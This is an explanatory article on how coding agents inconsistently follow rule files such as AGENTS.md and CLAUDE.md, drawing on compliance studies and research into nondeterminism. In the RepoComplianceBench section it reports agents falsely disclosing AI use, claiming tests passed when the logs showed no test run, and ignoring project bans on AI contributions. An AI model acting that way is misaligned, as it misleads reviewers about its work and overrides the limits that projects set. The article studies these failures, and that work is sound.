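# Inconsistent rule-following by AI coding assistants and how experienced engineers detect it

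## What are rule files, and what counts as following a rule?

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a programming task done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Developers give these agents standing instructions in rule files, which are text files with names such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or copilot-instructions.md. These files sit in the repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history), and the agent loads them before or during its work. A typical rule file lists the commands that build and test the project, describes how the code is laid out, and sets conventions for new code. Agents follow many of these rules and break others, and they sometimes break a rule in one file after following it in a neighbouring file.

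### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex. The harness assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive, from built-in instructions, tool descriptions and the developer's request. The model then produces either a final message for the developer or a tool call, such as a command to print a file's contents. If it produces a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message instead of a tool call.

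Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the same cycle with the request "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for the developer's approval before each file edit and command. In auto mode, which recent versions use by default in the terminal, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, and the developer may see the edits only after the work is finished.

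The agent stops when the model's output amounts to a claim that the work is finished. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops working on an ordinary request when it "judges it has completed the task or needs additional context". This basic loop doesn't check the finished code against the rule file, and it runs tests only if the model requests them.

A session is one continuous piece of work by an agent, from the opening request to the final change. A run is one execution of a task from a fixed starting state, and repeated runs use the same prompt, files and settings. The prompt grows throughout a session because every tool call and its output stay in it. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, limits this growth. When a session approaches that limit, the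 harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary so that work can continue, which is called compaction.

### How the rule file reaches the model

Codex looks for rule files once per run, before any other work. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it reads a personal file from the developer's home directory, then checks each directory from the project root down to the one where it was started, taking at most one file from each. It joins the texts with blank lines and stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, unless the developer raises the limit. The combined text goes into the prompt, where each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Bolin lists the roles, from most to least weight, as system, developer, user and assistant. Codex sends its own description of file permissions with the developer role. It gathers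 the "user instructions" from several sources and sends them with the user role, which the typed request also has. InfoQ (2026), summarising Bolin's post, names AGENTS.md among these inputs.

Claude Code works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, it loads each CLAUDE.md in the working directory and in every directory above it, and passes the contents to the model as a user message after the system prompt. A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory loads only once the agent reads or edits another file there. Anthropic says Claude treats this text as "context, not enforced configuration", with "no guarantee of strict compliance". Similarly, but in milder terms, OpenAI says in its *Customization* guide that AGENTS.md "shapes behavior".

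If a developer denies access to a file in Claude Code's permission settings, the harness refuses access whatever the model produces. A sentence in CLAUDE.md forbidding the same access only changes the text from which the model generates its next step. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, similarly distinguishes the tool's configuration file, which holds "hard runtime controls", from AGENTS.md, which holds instructions in natural language. The harness also enforces hooks, which are scripts it runs at fixed points, such as before a command or after an edit.

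These loading rules also mean that a rule in the repository may never reach the prompt, which is a configuration problem that rewording the rule won't fix. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. A private CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so adding one for personal notes stops Claude Code from reading the team's shared AGENTS.md in that developer's sessions. Compaction can also remove rules from the prompt. Afterwards, Claude Code reloads the CLAUDE.md at the project root from disk, but it reloads one in a subdirectory only when the agent next opens a file there. An instruction that the developer only typed into the conversation may be lost.

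OpenAI and Anthropic describe conflicts between loaded rules differently. OpenAI says that files closer to the working directory override broader ones "because they appear later in the combined prompt". Anthropic says that Claude Code joins its files without any of them overriding another, and that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" when instructions contradict each other. The mechanism looks nearly identical, since both tools normally keep the broader rule in the prompt with the narrower one. Whether the later rule takes precedence then depends on the model.

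### How common the files are and what they contain

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports a census, taken on 16 October 2026, of 22,854 popular public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. The census covered thirteen programming languages, and each repository had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and a code update in the previous 90 days. An AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md was in the root directory of 6,006 repositories (26.3%). The share was 59.6% among the 89 repositories with at least 100,000 stars, and it ranged by language from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. Where a repository had both files, one usually just pointed to the other. The census recorded whether the files existed, which doesn't show whether anyone ran an agent on the project, and it excluded private company code.

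For the contents, the most careful count by hand comes from Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*. They collected 2,303 rule files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 repositories, and two inspectors sorted a sample of 332 into sixteen types of instruction, with a third settling disagreements. A file could belong to several types. The five most common were these, each with an instruction from one of the files that the study reproduces, in shortened form:

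| Type of instruction | Share of files | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | In tests, find page elements by role, never by CSS selector |
| Implementation details | 70.8% | Use only ASCII characters in source files |
| Architecture | 68.1% | Put business logic in `src/core` |
| Development process | 65.1% | Run formatting, type checks and tests before pushing |
| Build and run | 63.0% | Use `npm run build` for the production build |

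Security appeared in 14.8% of the files and performance in 14.5%. (Some later papers also give 14.5% for security.) Zarzycki used a language model to label the census files with the same sixteen types and, after correcting for the model's tendency to assign too many, estimated that 28% covered security (interval 22% to 33%). The two samples differ in date and sampling method, so the gap does not show that developers care more about security than before. On either figure, most projects give their agents no written guidance on security.

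The median set of instructions in the census had 818 words, and 98.2% of the sets contained at least one rule. On average, about half of the statements in a repository were rules, while the rest described the project or referred to commands and documents. About three quarters of the directives came without a reason. The files also tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that a typical revision of a CLAUDE.md added 57 words, whereas the median deletion was under 15 words for all three tools.

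### Deciding whether an agent followed a rule

Some text in a rule file, such as a paragraph explaining what the product does, cannot be followed or broken. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measures compliance only with instructions that are explicit, actionable and observable. An explicit instruction is stated directly in the file, and an actionable one prescribes a concrete behaviour. An instruction is observable if someone can check whether it was followed by inspecting the files the agent produced or changed, without guessing at what the model intended. An agent complies when a change that the instruction applies to does what the instruction prescribes.

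The compliance rate is the share of cases where the agent followed a rule, out of those where the rule applied. A rule about test selectors doesn't apply to a documentation change, and counting that change as compliance would inflate the rate. Identifying the cases where a rule applies takes some care because rules come with conditions. In Zarzycki's census, 54.7% of repositories had at least one rule tied to a point in the workflow, and 53.7% had at least one stated exception.

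Many rules about process are also not observable in Voria and colleagues' sense. If a rule says "Run `npm test` before committing" and the tests pass, running them leaves no mark on the code, so a reviewer who has only the finished code cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule. The evidence is in the session record, which Claude Code saves as a plain text file on the developer's machine.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

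Developers who complain that an agent follows rules inconsistently may mean any of three patterns. The examples here are invented, but their rules come from real files or the vendors' documentation.

An agent can follow a rule in one run of a task and break it in another. For example, a project has a rule that API handlers, the functions that answer requests from other programs, go in `src/api/handlers/`. A developer asks for a new handler that exports invoices, and the agent writes a working one in each of two runs with the same prompt and files. In one run it creates the handler in that directory, but in the other it adds the function to an existing billing module elsewhere.

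An agent can follow a rule in one place and break it in another within the same session. For example, a rule requires the agent to find page elements by role and never by CSS selector. When asked to write tests for five pages, the agent writes four test files that comply and a fifth that uses a CSS selector. The rule was in force for the whole session, and the first four files show that the agent could follow it.

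An agent can follow one rule in a file consistently and ignore another. For example, an AGENTS.md file might require running `npm run lint` before a pull request and updating `docs/` whenever a public utility changes behaviour. The agent might run the lint command every time but never update the documentation.

A single compliance rate doesn't show which of these is happening. Suppose ten rules apply equally often. An agent that always follows eight of them and never follows the other two scores 80%, and so does an agent that follows each rule 80% of the time. Repeating the task would quickly reveal the second agent's inconsistency, but it would show nothing new about the first, which breaks the same two rules every time. Voria and colleagues found a sharp always-or-never split in real projects, so the distinction matters in practice.

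### Silent deviations and ambiguous rules

Some broken rules are easy to notice. A developer normally receives an agent's work as a diff, a line-by-line record of what a change adds, removes and alters. In a team, the diff usually arrives in a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. Many projects also use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. If the agent indents with four spaces when the rule requires two, and CI checks formatting, the check fails and everyone can see the failure.

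Without that check, the same four spaces are a silent deviation, which is a departure from a rule or requirement that no test, error or message from the agent reveals. Wrong indentation is fairly harmless. A more serious example involves the rule in the table that business logic belongs in `src/core`, which comes from a browser extension whose background scripts should only coordinate. If an agent writes the logic into a background script, the extension still runs and passes its tests, and the agent reports that the feature is complete. Whether a deviation is silent thus depends on the project's checks as much as on the rule. When a test fails, its output goes back into the prompt, and the model can respond to it in the next step. A silent deviation adds nothing to the prompt that would point to the error, so the agent is less likely to fix it.

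An agent can also depart from what a developer wanted without breaking any rule. One AGENTS.md that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce requires documentation comments on exported functions, which anyone can check by looking at the code. The same file requires inline comments "explaining non-obvious code". Two competent engineers could disagree about whether a dense line needs a comment, and neither could show that the agent had broken the rule by leaving it out. Anthropic advises developers to write instructions "concrete enough to verify", such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly".

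Zarzycki's models classed only 3.5% of directives as vague, though 40.5% of repositories had at least one vague directive. The 3.5% figure probably understates the problem, because readers can disagree about lines that look clear. When Zarzycki labelled 60 statements before seeing the models' labels, he and the models agreed on whether a statement was a description or a rule in 82–83% of cases, excluding references. This check involved one person and a small sample, and it tested classification, not compliance. Still, people need to settle whether a line is a rule before they can say that an agent broke it. An agent that interprets "non-obvious" strictly in one run and loosely in the next will also look inconsistent to its users, even if both results are defensible.

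## How often do coding agents follow the rules they are given?

On average, agents follow somewhat more than half of the rules that researchers can check. Voria and colleagues found a rate of 59.8% for commits (saved sets of changes) in real projects. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports about 57% for newer models on test tasks. Both averages include large differences between rules, with agents obeying some nearly every time and others almost never. In many cases, agents never read the rule they broke.

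### Measuring compliance in real commits

Voria and colleagues combined the rule files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had collected with AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. Because developers revise their rule files, the researchers split each file's history into one snapshot per distinct version and linked every commit to the snapshot in force when the agent made it. They kept only commits with strong evidence that an agent wrote them, such as a bot account. This left 621 snapshots and 6,541 commits from 268 repositories that used GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or Codex. Most commits were small, with a median of one file changed.

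To extract the instructions, the researchers worked through 15 snapshots by hand to settle their criteria, then had a small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, apply them to the whole collection. It found 14,902 candidate statements and classed 6,552 of them (44.0%) as explicit, actionable and observable. One researcher then checked 84 snapshots and found that the model had missed only one genuine instruction. However, its observability labels were correct only 85% of the time, and most of the errors were unobservable instructions labelled as observable. In the hand-checked sample, only 27.7% of instructions met all three criteria.

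A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, turned the instructions into checking scripts. For each instruction it wrote ten candidate scripts and ten tests. Each test consisted of two invented commits, one that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. For a rule that method names must use camelCase, one commit might add a method called `sendInvoice` and the other `send_invoice`, and a working script would accept the first and reject the second. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two tests and if another of the ten scripts largely agreed with it. They obtained an accepted script for 4,123 instructions (62.9%).

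Finally, the researchers matched each script to the commits where its rule could apply. Each script ran only on commits that changed a type of file found in its own tests. About half of the scripts had no such commits to run on. The other 2,053 produced 18,594 verdicts, each on one instruction in one commit.

The results therefore cover 13.8% of the statements that the first model extracted, and the selection is uneven. Most instructions to run a command were excluded as unobservable, and only 18 security instructions remained.

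### Agents followed most rules always or never

Voria and colleagues got the 59.8% figure by averaging the compliance rates of individual instructions. Few instructions had rates near that average. Agents followed 1,116 instructions (54.4%) in every applicable commit, 766 (37.3%) in none, and 171 (8.3%) in only some. A team that checks a few rules and finds that agents obeyed them all therefore learns little about the other rules in its file.

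Rates also differed by type of instruction. These are the mean rates for the larger categories, with security added:

| Type of instruction | Instructions checked | Mean compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
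| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Only one of these differences is well supported. Agents followed instructions on implementation details more often than instructions on testing, and the gap remained both when the researchers excluded instructions with fewer than three applicable commits and when they excluded those with fewer than five. Agents also had a low rate of following instructions on development process, such as those about commit messages and branches, but only seven of these instructions had five or more applicable commits, too few for the same check.

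Copilot's commits had a mean compliance rate of 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained under the stricter thresholds. These differences are still weak grounds for choosing a tool, because each tool worked in different repositories under different rules, and the researchers did not adjust for the mix of categories. They also compared tools rather than models, so they report no rate for any particular model.

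### How reliable is the always-or-never split?

Many of the individual rates are based on very little evidence. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and 540 instructions (26.3%) had only one, so their rates could only be 0% or 100%.

The small number of commits per rule can't alone explain the split. If agents followed every rule with the same 60% probability, independently each time, a rule with three applicable commits would score 0% or 100% about 28% of the time, and a rule with five would do so about 9% of the time. Among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, Voria and colleagues found 86.2% at one extreme or the other.

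Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example as the rule. A rule file might tell agents to name each test file after the module it tests, "for example `parser.test.ts`". A script that checks for that exact name will fail almost every commit, even when the agent follows the convention.

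Other scripts are too lenient. Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% report compliance when a commit contains nothing for them to check. The matching step removes many of these results, but it considers only file type. A commit that edits any TypeScript file therefore counts as relevant to a rule about one particular kind of TypeScript file, and a lenient script will record compliance even if the commit contains no file of that kind.

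Scripts that are too strict or too lenient tend to repeat the same error on commit after commit, so they make some rules falsely appear to be never or always followed, even when there are plenty of commits. Voria and colleagues describe their non-compliance figure as a minimum because lenient scripts miss violations. Elsewhere they acknowledge that over-strict scripts inflate it and that they cannot quantify the net effect, which is the safer reading. If the spot check is representative, nearly 600 of the 2,053 compliance rates come from scripts that measure something other than the rule.

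The scripts also examined whole files instead of only the lines an agent had changed, so a badly named method already in a file could count against the agent in every later commit to that file. The researchers had no comparable commits made without the rule, so some of the "always" cases may reflect what the agent would have done anyway.

The split is probably real, given how far it exceeds what chance would produce, but the exact shares are uncertain.

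Even a perfectly measured split would not show that repeated runs of the same task agree. The commits in the dataset come from different tasks at different times, and nobody ran any of those tasks twice. If an agent follows a rule nine times out of ten, there is a 73% chance that three commits in a row will all comply and the rule will appear as "always followed". Also, if developers have an agent correct a mistake before it commits, the dataset contains only the corrected version.

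### Did the agent see the instruction?

When an agent breaks a rule in a real project, an outsider often can't tell whether the agent ignored the rule or never received it. The best example is a study of log statements, the lines of code that record what a program does while it runs. Engineers rely on them to diagnose failures, but leaving one out rarely makes a test fail, so breaking a logging rule usually causes no visible error.

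In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) examined 4,550 pull requests by agents in 81 repositories. They report that agents failed to comply with logging requests 67% of the time, but this figure seems to rest on only 15 pull requests. The researchers could see a linked task description or a rule file for 1,308 of the pull requests, and only 61 of those came with an explicit logging instruction. In 15 of the 61, the instruction was in the task description, and agents failed to follow it in 10 of those 15, which matches the 67%.

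In the other 46 cases, the instruction was in a rule file. In 36 of them, the instruction was to add log statements, and agents did so in three (8.3%). In the remaining ten, all from one project, the instruction was to remove debugging statements before committing. No debugging statements remained in any of the ten, though Ouatiti and colleagues point out that the agents may never have written any.

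The 8.3% has at least two possible explanations besides agents ignoring the rule. Some tools may not have passed the rule file to the model, and the researchers seem to have counted every pull request made under such a rule, including any that needed no new log statement. Their comparison with other pull requests is more informative. Agents changed logging in 14.8% of the pull requests with a logging instruction and 20.8% of those without one, a difference small enough to be chance, so the instructions had no visible effect. The models that the researchers mention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are several generations old.

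*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirements in the task description, so there is no doubt that the agent received them. The study gave six coding agents 20 programming problems, mostly in C++, and asked for complete, working projects. An automatic judge ran the code against tests. Scripts and a language model separately checked for broken requirements that the tests would miss.

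The agents broke some clear requirements. They used forbidden libraries, gave the finished program the wrong name, left out required files and edited templates they were told to leave alone. Some saved their work locally but never pushed it to the shared repository, so their submissions were incomplete. In a train-ticketing task, every agent built the user accounts and the timetable search but left out the seat management system.

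Lu and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't report how often each occurred, and they ran each combination of agent and model only once per problem. Their scores do show that writing working code and meeting stated requirements are partly separate skills. Codex with GPT-5 scored highest for working code, at 76.7 out of 100, and scored 82.3 in the review. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest in the review, at 89.3, but only 63.8 for working code. The review also covered qualities such as readability, so its score is only a rough measure of compliance.

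### Rules that agents have to look up

Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions made with AI, and they often keep them in a contributor guide or a pull-request template, where an agent sees them only if it opens the file. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents find and follow such rules. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, has 106 tasks from 49 repositories, each based on a real bug report. Every task tests one of four rules:

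- disclose the use of AI
- run the required checks
- leave a certain step to a human
- make no contribution at all, because the project bans AI-generated work

They tested four agents, each a pairing of a tool with a model. In the basic condition the agent received the repository as it stood and a request to fix the bug. If it broke the rule, the researchers sent one message that named the exact rule and asked the agent to correct its submission. The table shows the share of compliant runs before and after that message:

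| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (OpenCode) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Codex) | GPT-5.5 (Codex) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | 23% → 81% | 17% → 55% | 40% → 96% | 37% → 97% |
| Run required checks | 54% → 97% | 4% → 100% | 92% → 100% | 42% → 90% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Refuse to contribute | 0% → 13% | 0% → 7% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 23% |

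In the basic condition, agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), and 242 of the 248 violations happened in runs where the agent never opened it. GPT-5.5's 92% for running checks therefore mostly reflects its habits rather than obedience to the project's rule. That figure may not predict how often the model will follow a rule that asks for something it doesn't do by habit.

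The researchers also copied the rule word for word into AGENTS.md, which the agents load automatically. Disclosure rose from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 17% to 60% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did not improve for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of runs with the required checks fell slightly for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and barely changed for the other agents. In their summary, Yang and colleagues credit reminders and quoted rules with improving both disclosure and checking, but their figures support this only for disclosure. The direct message after the violation was what improved checking.

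Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, and in some runs an agent ticked a box saying no AI was involved. Agents also wrote that all tests passed when the command log contained no matching test run. A reviewer who relied on the descriptions would have accepted these pull requests as compliant.

The zeros in the bottom two rows are harder to interpret. A ban on AI contributions conflicts directly with the user's request to fix the bug, so obeying it means declining the task, which is a much bigger step than running one more command. The agents were working in a closed test environment, where a finished patch and a written description stood in for a real submission. Preparing a patch for a human to look at arguably doesn't break a ban on submitting one, though that defence is weaker after the follow-up message, which quoted the ban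 and asked the agent to withdraw its work. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in seven of 30. The results for leaving a step to a human come from only nine or ten runs per agent, and zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate as high as 34%.

### Results for newer models

Dang and colleagues published the most recent of these measurements in October 2026. They collected 823 mandatory rules from the contributor documentation of twelve open-source projects, including Django, and wrote a program to check each one. They gave agents 500 bug-fixing tasks from those projects and asked for a complete contribution, with commits and a pull-request description. They tested four models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, and ran each in two open-source harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands.

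In one condition, the prompt told the agents where to find the project's documentation and asked them to read it before starting. They fixed the bug in 75% to 94% of runs, depending on the model and harness, but followed only 52% to 64% of the rules that applied. On average, they tried to open the documentation in 28.9% of runs and got any text from it in 12.6%. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2.8%.

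In the other condition, the researchers put all of a project's rules into one local file and told the agents to read it. The agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and compliance rose by almost nine percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands had the highest compliance, at 71.2%. Retrieval is only part of the problem, since even this agent broke more than a quarter of the applicable rules with the full list available.

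The list helped more with some rules than others. In OpenHands, compliance with rules on commits, such as the length of the summary line, rose from 63.4% to 90.1%. Compliance with rules on language style rose only from 84.2% to 85.9%, probably because the models already write code in the usual style. Compliance was lowest in both conditions for rules on AI-assisted contributions, at 20.6% and 30.7%, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' findings.

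Because Dang and colleagues recorded every command, they could also check rules about process, which Voria and colleagues mostly had to leave out. In the runs that fixed the bug, 50.3% of the violations were in the process, such as committing without running the test suite, rather than in the finished contribution.

Their checking programs were more reliable than the scripts in the commit study. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the programs and accepted 87.2%. The researchers acknowledge that 64% of the programs only approximate the rule they check.

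No study here measures how well the newest and strongest models follow rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes gains in agentic coding over Claude Opus 4.8, but a model that codes better doesn't necessarily follow rules better. When agents had to find the rules themselves in mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna fixed more bugs than Kimi K2.5 (78.6% against 74.6%) but followed fewer rules (51.8% against 55.9%). When the rules were in a local file, GPT-5.6 Luna's compliance rose to 67.6% and Kimi K2.5's to only 56.9%. Kimi K2.5 opened the file in fewer than half of its runs, despite being instructed to read it.

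## Why does the same rule hold in one run and fail in the next?

A language model usually chooses each piece of its output partly at random, so two runs from the same starting state can diverge at any point. A small early difference can change which files an agent opens, and therefore what text is in the prompt when the rule applies. The model or the tool can also change between runs without the developer noticing. The effect of such a change looks much like chance, but repeating the task won't average it out.

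### Sampling and temperature

A model produces one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability of choosing it, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the choice varies. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude's draw includes only the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, typically 99% or 99.9%.

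Take the rule against CSS selectors in tests, and suppose the agent has just written `page.` in a new test. Two continuations are plausible. `getByRole` follows the rule and has a score of 2.0, while `locator` leads to a CSS selector and has a score of 1.2. (The scores are invented, and the example treats each continuation as a single token and ignores all others.) With two options, only the gap of 0.8 between the scores counts:

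$$p_{\text{follow}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8/T}}$$

At temperature 1, the agent follows the rule 69% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the effect of the gap in scores and raises that figure to 83%. The rule was in the prompt in both cases and may be why `getByRole` scored higher, but the agent still breaks it in 31% of runs at temperature 1 and 17% at temperature 0.5.

The same arithmetic applies within a session. If the agent makes this choice in five test files at temperature 1, and the choices are independent, all five files follow the rule only 16% of the time. In practice, the choices are not independent, because the files already written stay in the prompt and influence the later scores.

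A lower temperature makes the model choose the higher-scoring option more often, even if that option breaks the rule. If the two scores were swapped, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce compliance from 31% to 17%.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee repetition

The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, so by convention temperature 0 means always taking the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but the same prompt often still produces different outputs because the scores vary slightly between runs.

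Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1004 to 1000, so adding 4 to 1000 twice still gives 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 plus 8 rounds to 1010. The total depends on the order of the additions, and a model's scores come from a very large number of such sums.

On a shared server, other people's requests can affect the order in which the model's calculations add numbers. The server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with demand. The arithmetic routines split long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

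*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, sets out this explanation. It reports that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gives exactly the same result each time, and that generating text usually involves no step that depends on which processor finishes first. Both points count against a common earlier explanation, that results vary because parallel processors finish their share of a sum in an unpredictable order.

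Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

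The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program teams can use to run models on their own hardware. Developers who use a hosted model depend on the provider to offer such a mode.

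Faults in the server software can also affect a model's output at temperature 0. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that one type of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at that setting.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they normally change which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost equal scores. They would almost certainly not reverse a gap of 0.8. But an agent's run contains thousands of other choices, and a near-tie in any of them can change what the agent does before it reaches the line where the rule applies.

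### How a small difference grows

A change in wording that a reader may not notice in a chatbot's reply may change a coding agent's next command. That command's output then goes into the prompt for every later step.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how early runs of the same task diverge. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real reported bugs and automated tests check the fixes. They repeated everything ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in total. With the model DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, a typical pair of runs first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1, and at the 56th even at temperature 0.

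In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to make Django's `Paginator` class, which divides long lists into pages, work in an ordinary Python loop. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model guessed the file's location and searched only that file. It found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. In the second run, the model searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

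Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to that first difference in wording. But they did not rerun the task from the point where the runs split, so later differences may have contributed just as much.

The files an agent opens can also determine whether a rule enters the prompt at all. In the invoice-export example, suppose the rule about where handlers go is in a CLAUDE.md inside `src/api/`. In one run the agent looks for existing handlers and opens the list of routes in `src/api/`, so Claude Code loads the rule. In another run it searches for "invoice", opens the billing module and adds the function there. It never opens a file in `src/api/`, so Claude Code never loads the rule.

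A rule in the root file would be in the prompt in both runs, but the text around it would differ. The first prompt would contain handlers that follow the rule, while the second would contain a billing module full of functions that break it, which the agent could imitate. Compliance also depends, more predictably, on the task, the length of the session and the wording of the rule.

Neither harness in the experiment used compaction, but commercial tools do. Compaction could add more variation if the summary keeps a detail in one run and drops it in another. Bjarnason and colleagues leave this possibility to future work.

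### How much do repeated runs differ?

Average scores over many tasks are fairly steady from run to run. In the SWE-bench experiment, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model, harness and temperature. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tested non-functional improvements, which change how well code works rather than what it does. Claude Code's pass rate in that test ranged from 67.1% to 71.9% over five runs.

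In *EvoWeb* (2026), newer models extended web applications over ten successive requests. Across three repeats, the standard deviation of the benchmark's grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 may be more consistent, but three repeats give only a rough estimate of the spread.

An average hides most of the variation, because tasks that go well in one run offset tasks that go badly. The SWE-bench experiment also shows what happened to individual tasks over five attempts:

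| Model and harness | Solved per attempt, on average | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the share of tasks with mixed results, which is 27% for Devstral-2 and 37% for DeepSWE-preview. A developer works on one task at a time, so these figures reflect everyday experience better than the spread of the averages does.

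Repeated runs can agree and still be wrong. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks at temperature 0.5. The commands and the resulting patches (code changes) varied a good deal between runs, but on most tasks either all five patches passed the tests or none did. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch every time and all five failed. A team that trusts a result because repeated runs agree on it could accept these failures.

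Mehta argues that the model misreads such a task the same way each time, on the grounds that its failed patches resemble one another much more than they resemble patches for unrelated tasks. This is weak evidence, since any two attempts at the same bug tend to edit the same part of the code. The pattern of outcomes is better evidence, and it resembles the always-or-never split that Voria and colleagues found for rules.

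All these studies count solved tasks. The most direct evidence about written rules comes from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026). Agents received a working program that predicts flight delays and were asked to improve its predictions. The instructions allowed almost any change to the program, with two important limits on data. The program could not learn from the answers in the evaluation file, except to decide when to stop training, and it could not compute statistics from the batch of flights it was predicting.

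In September 2026 they ran three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes), each with two models, 52 times per combination. The prompt, data, computing budget and machine type stayed the same. They then traced the use of data in every finished program and read each suspicious case. Ten of the 312 programs (3.2%) broke one of the two rules:

| Agent | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 0 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
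| OpenCode | 1 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| Hermes | 5 of 52 | 3 of 52 |

Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash followed the rules in 47 runs and broke them in five, although the researchers changed nothing between runs. The larger GLM-5.3 did no better than Flash, breaking the rules in eight of 156 runs compared with Flash's six.

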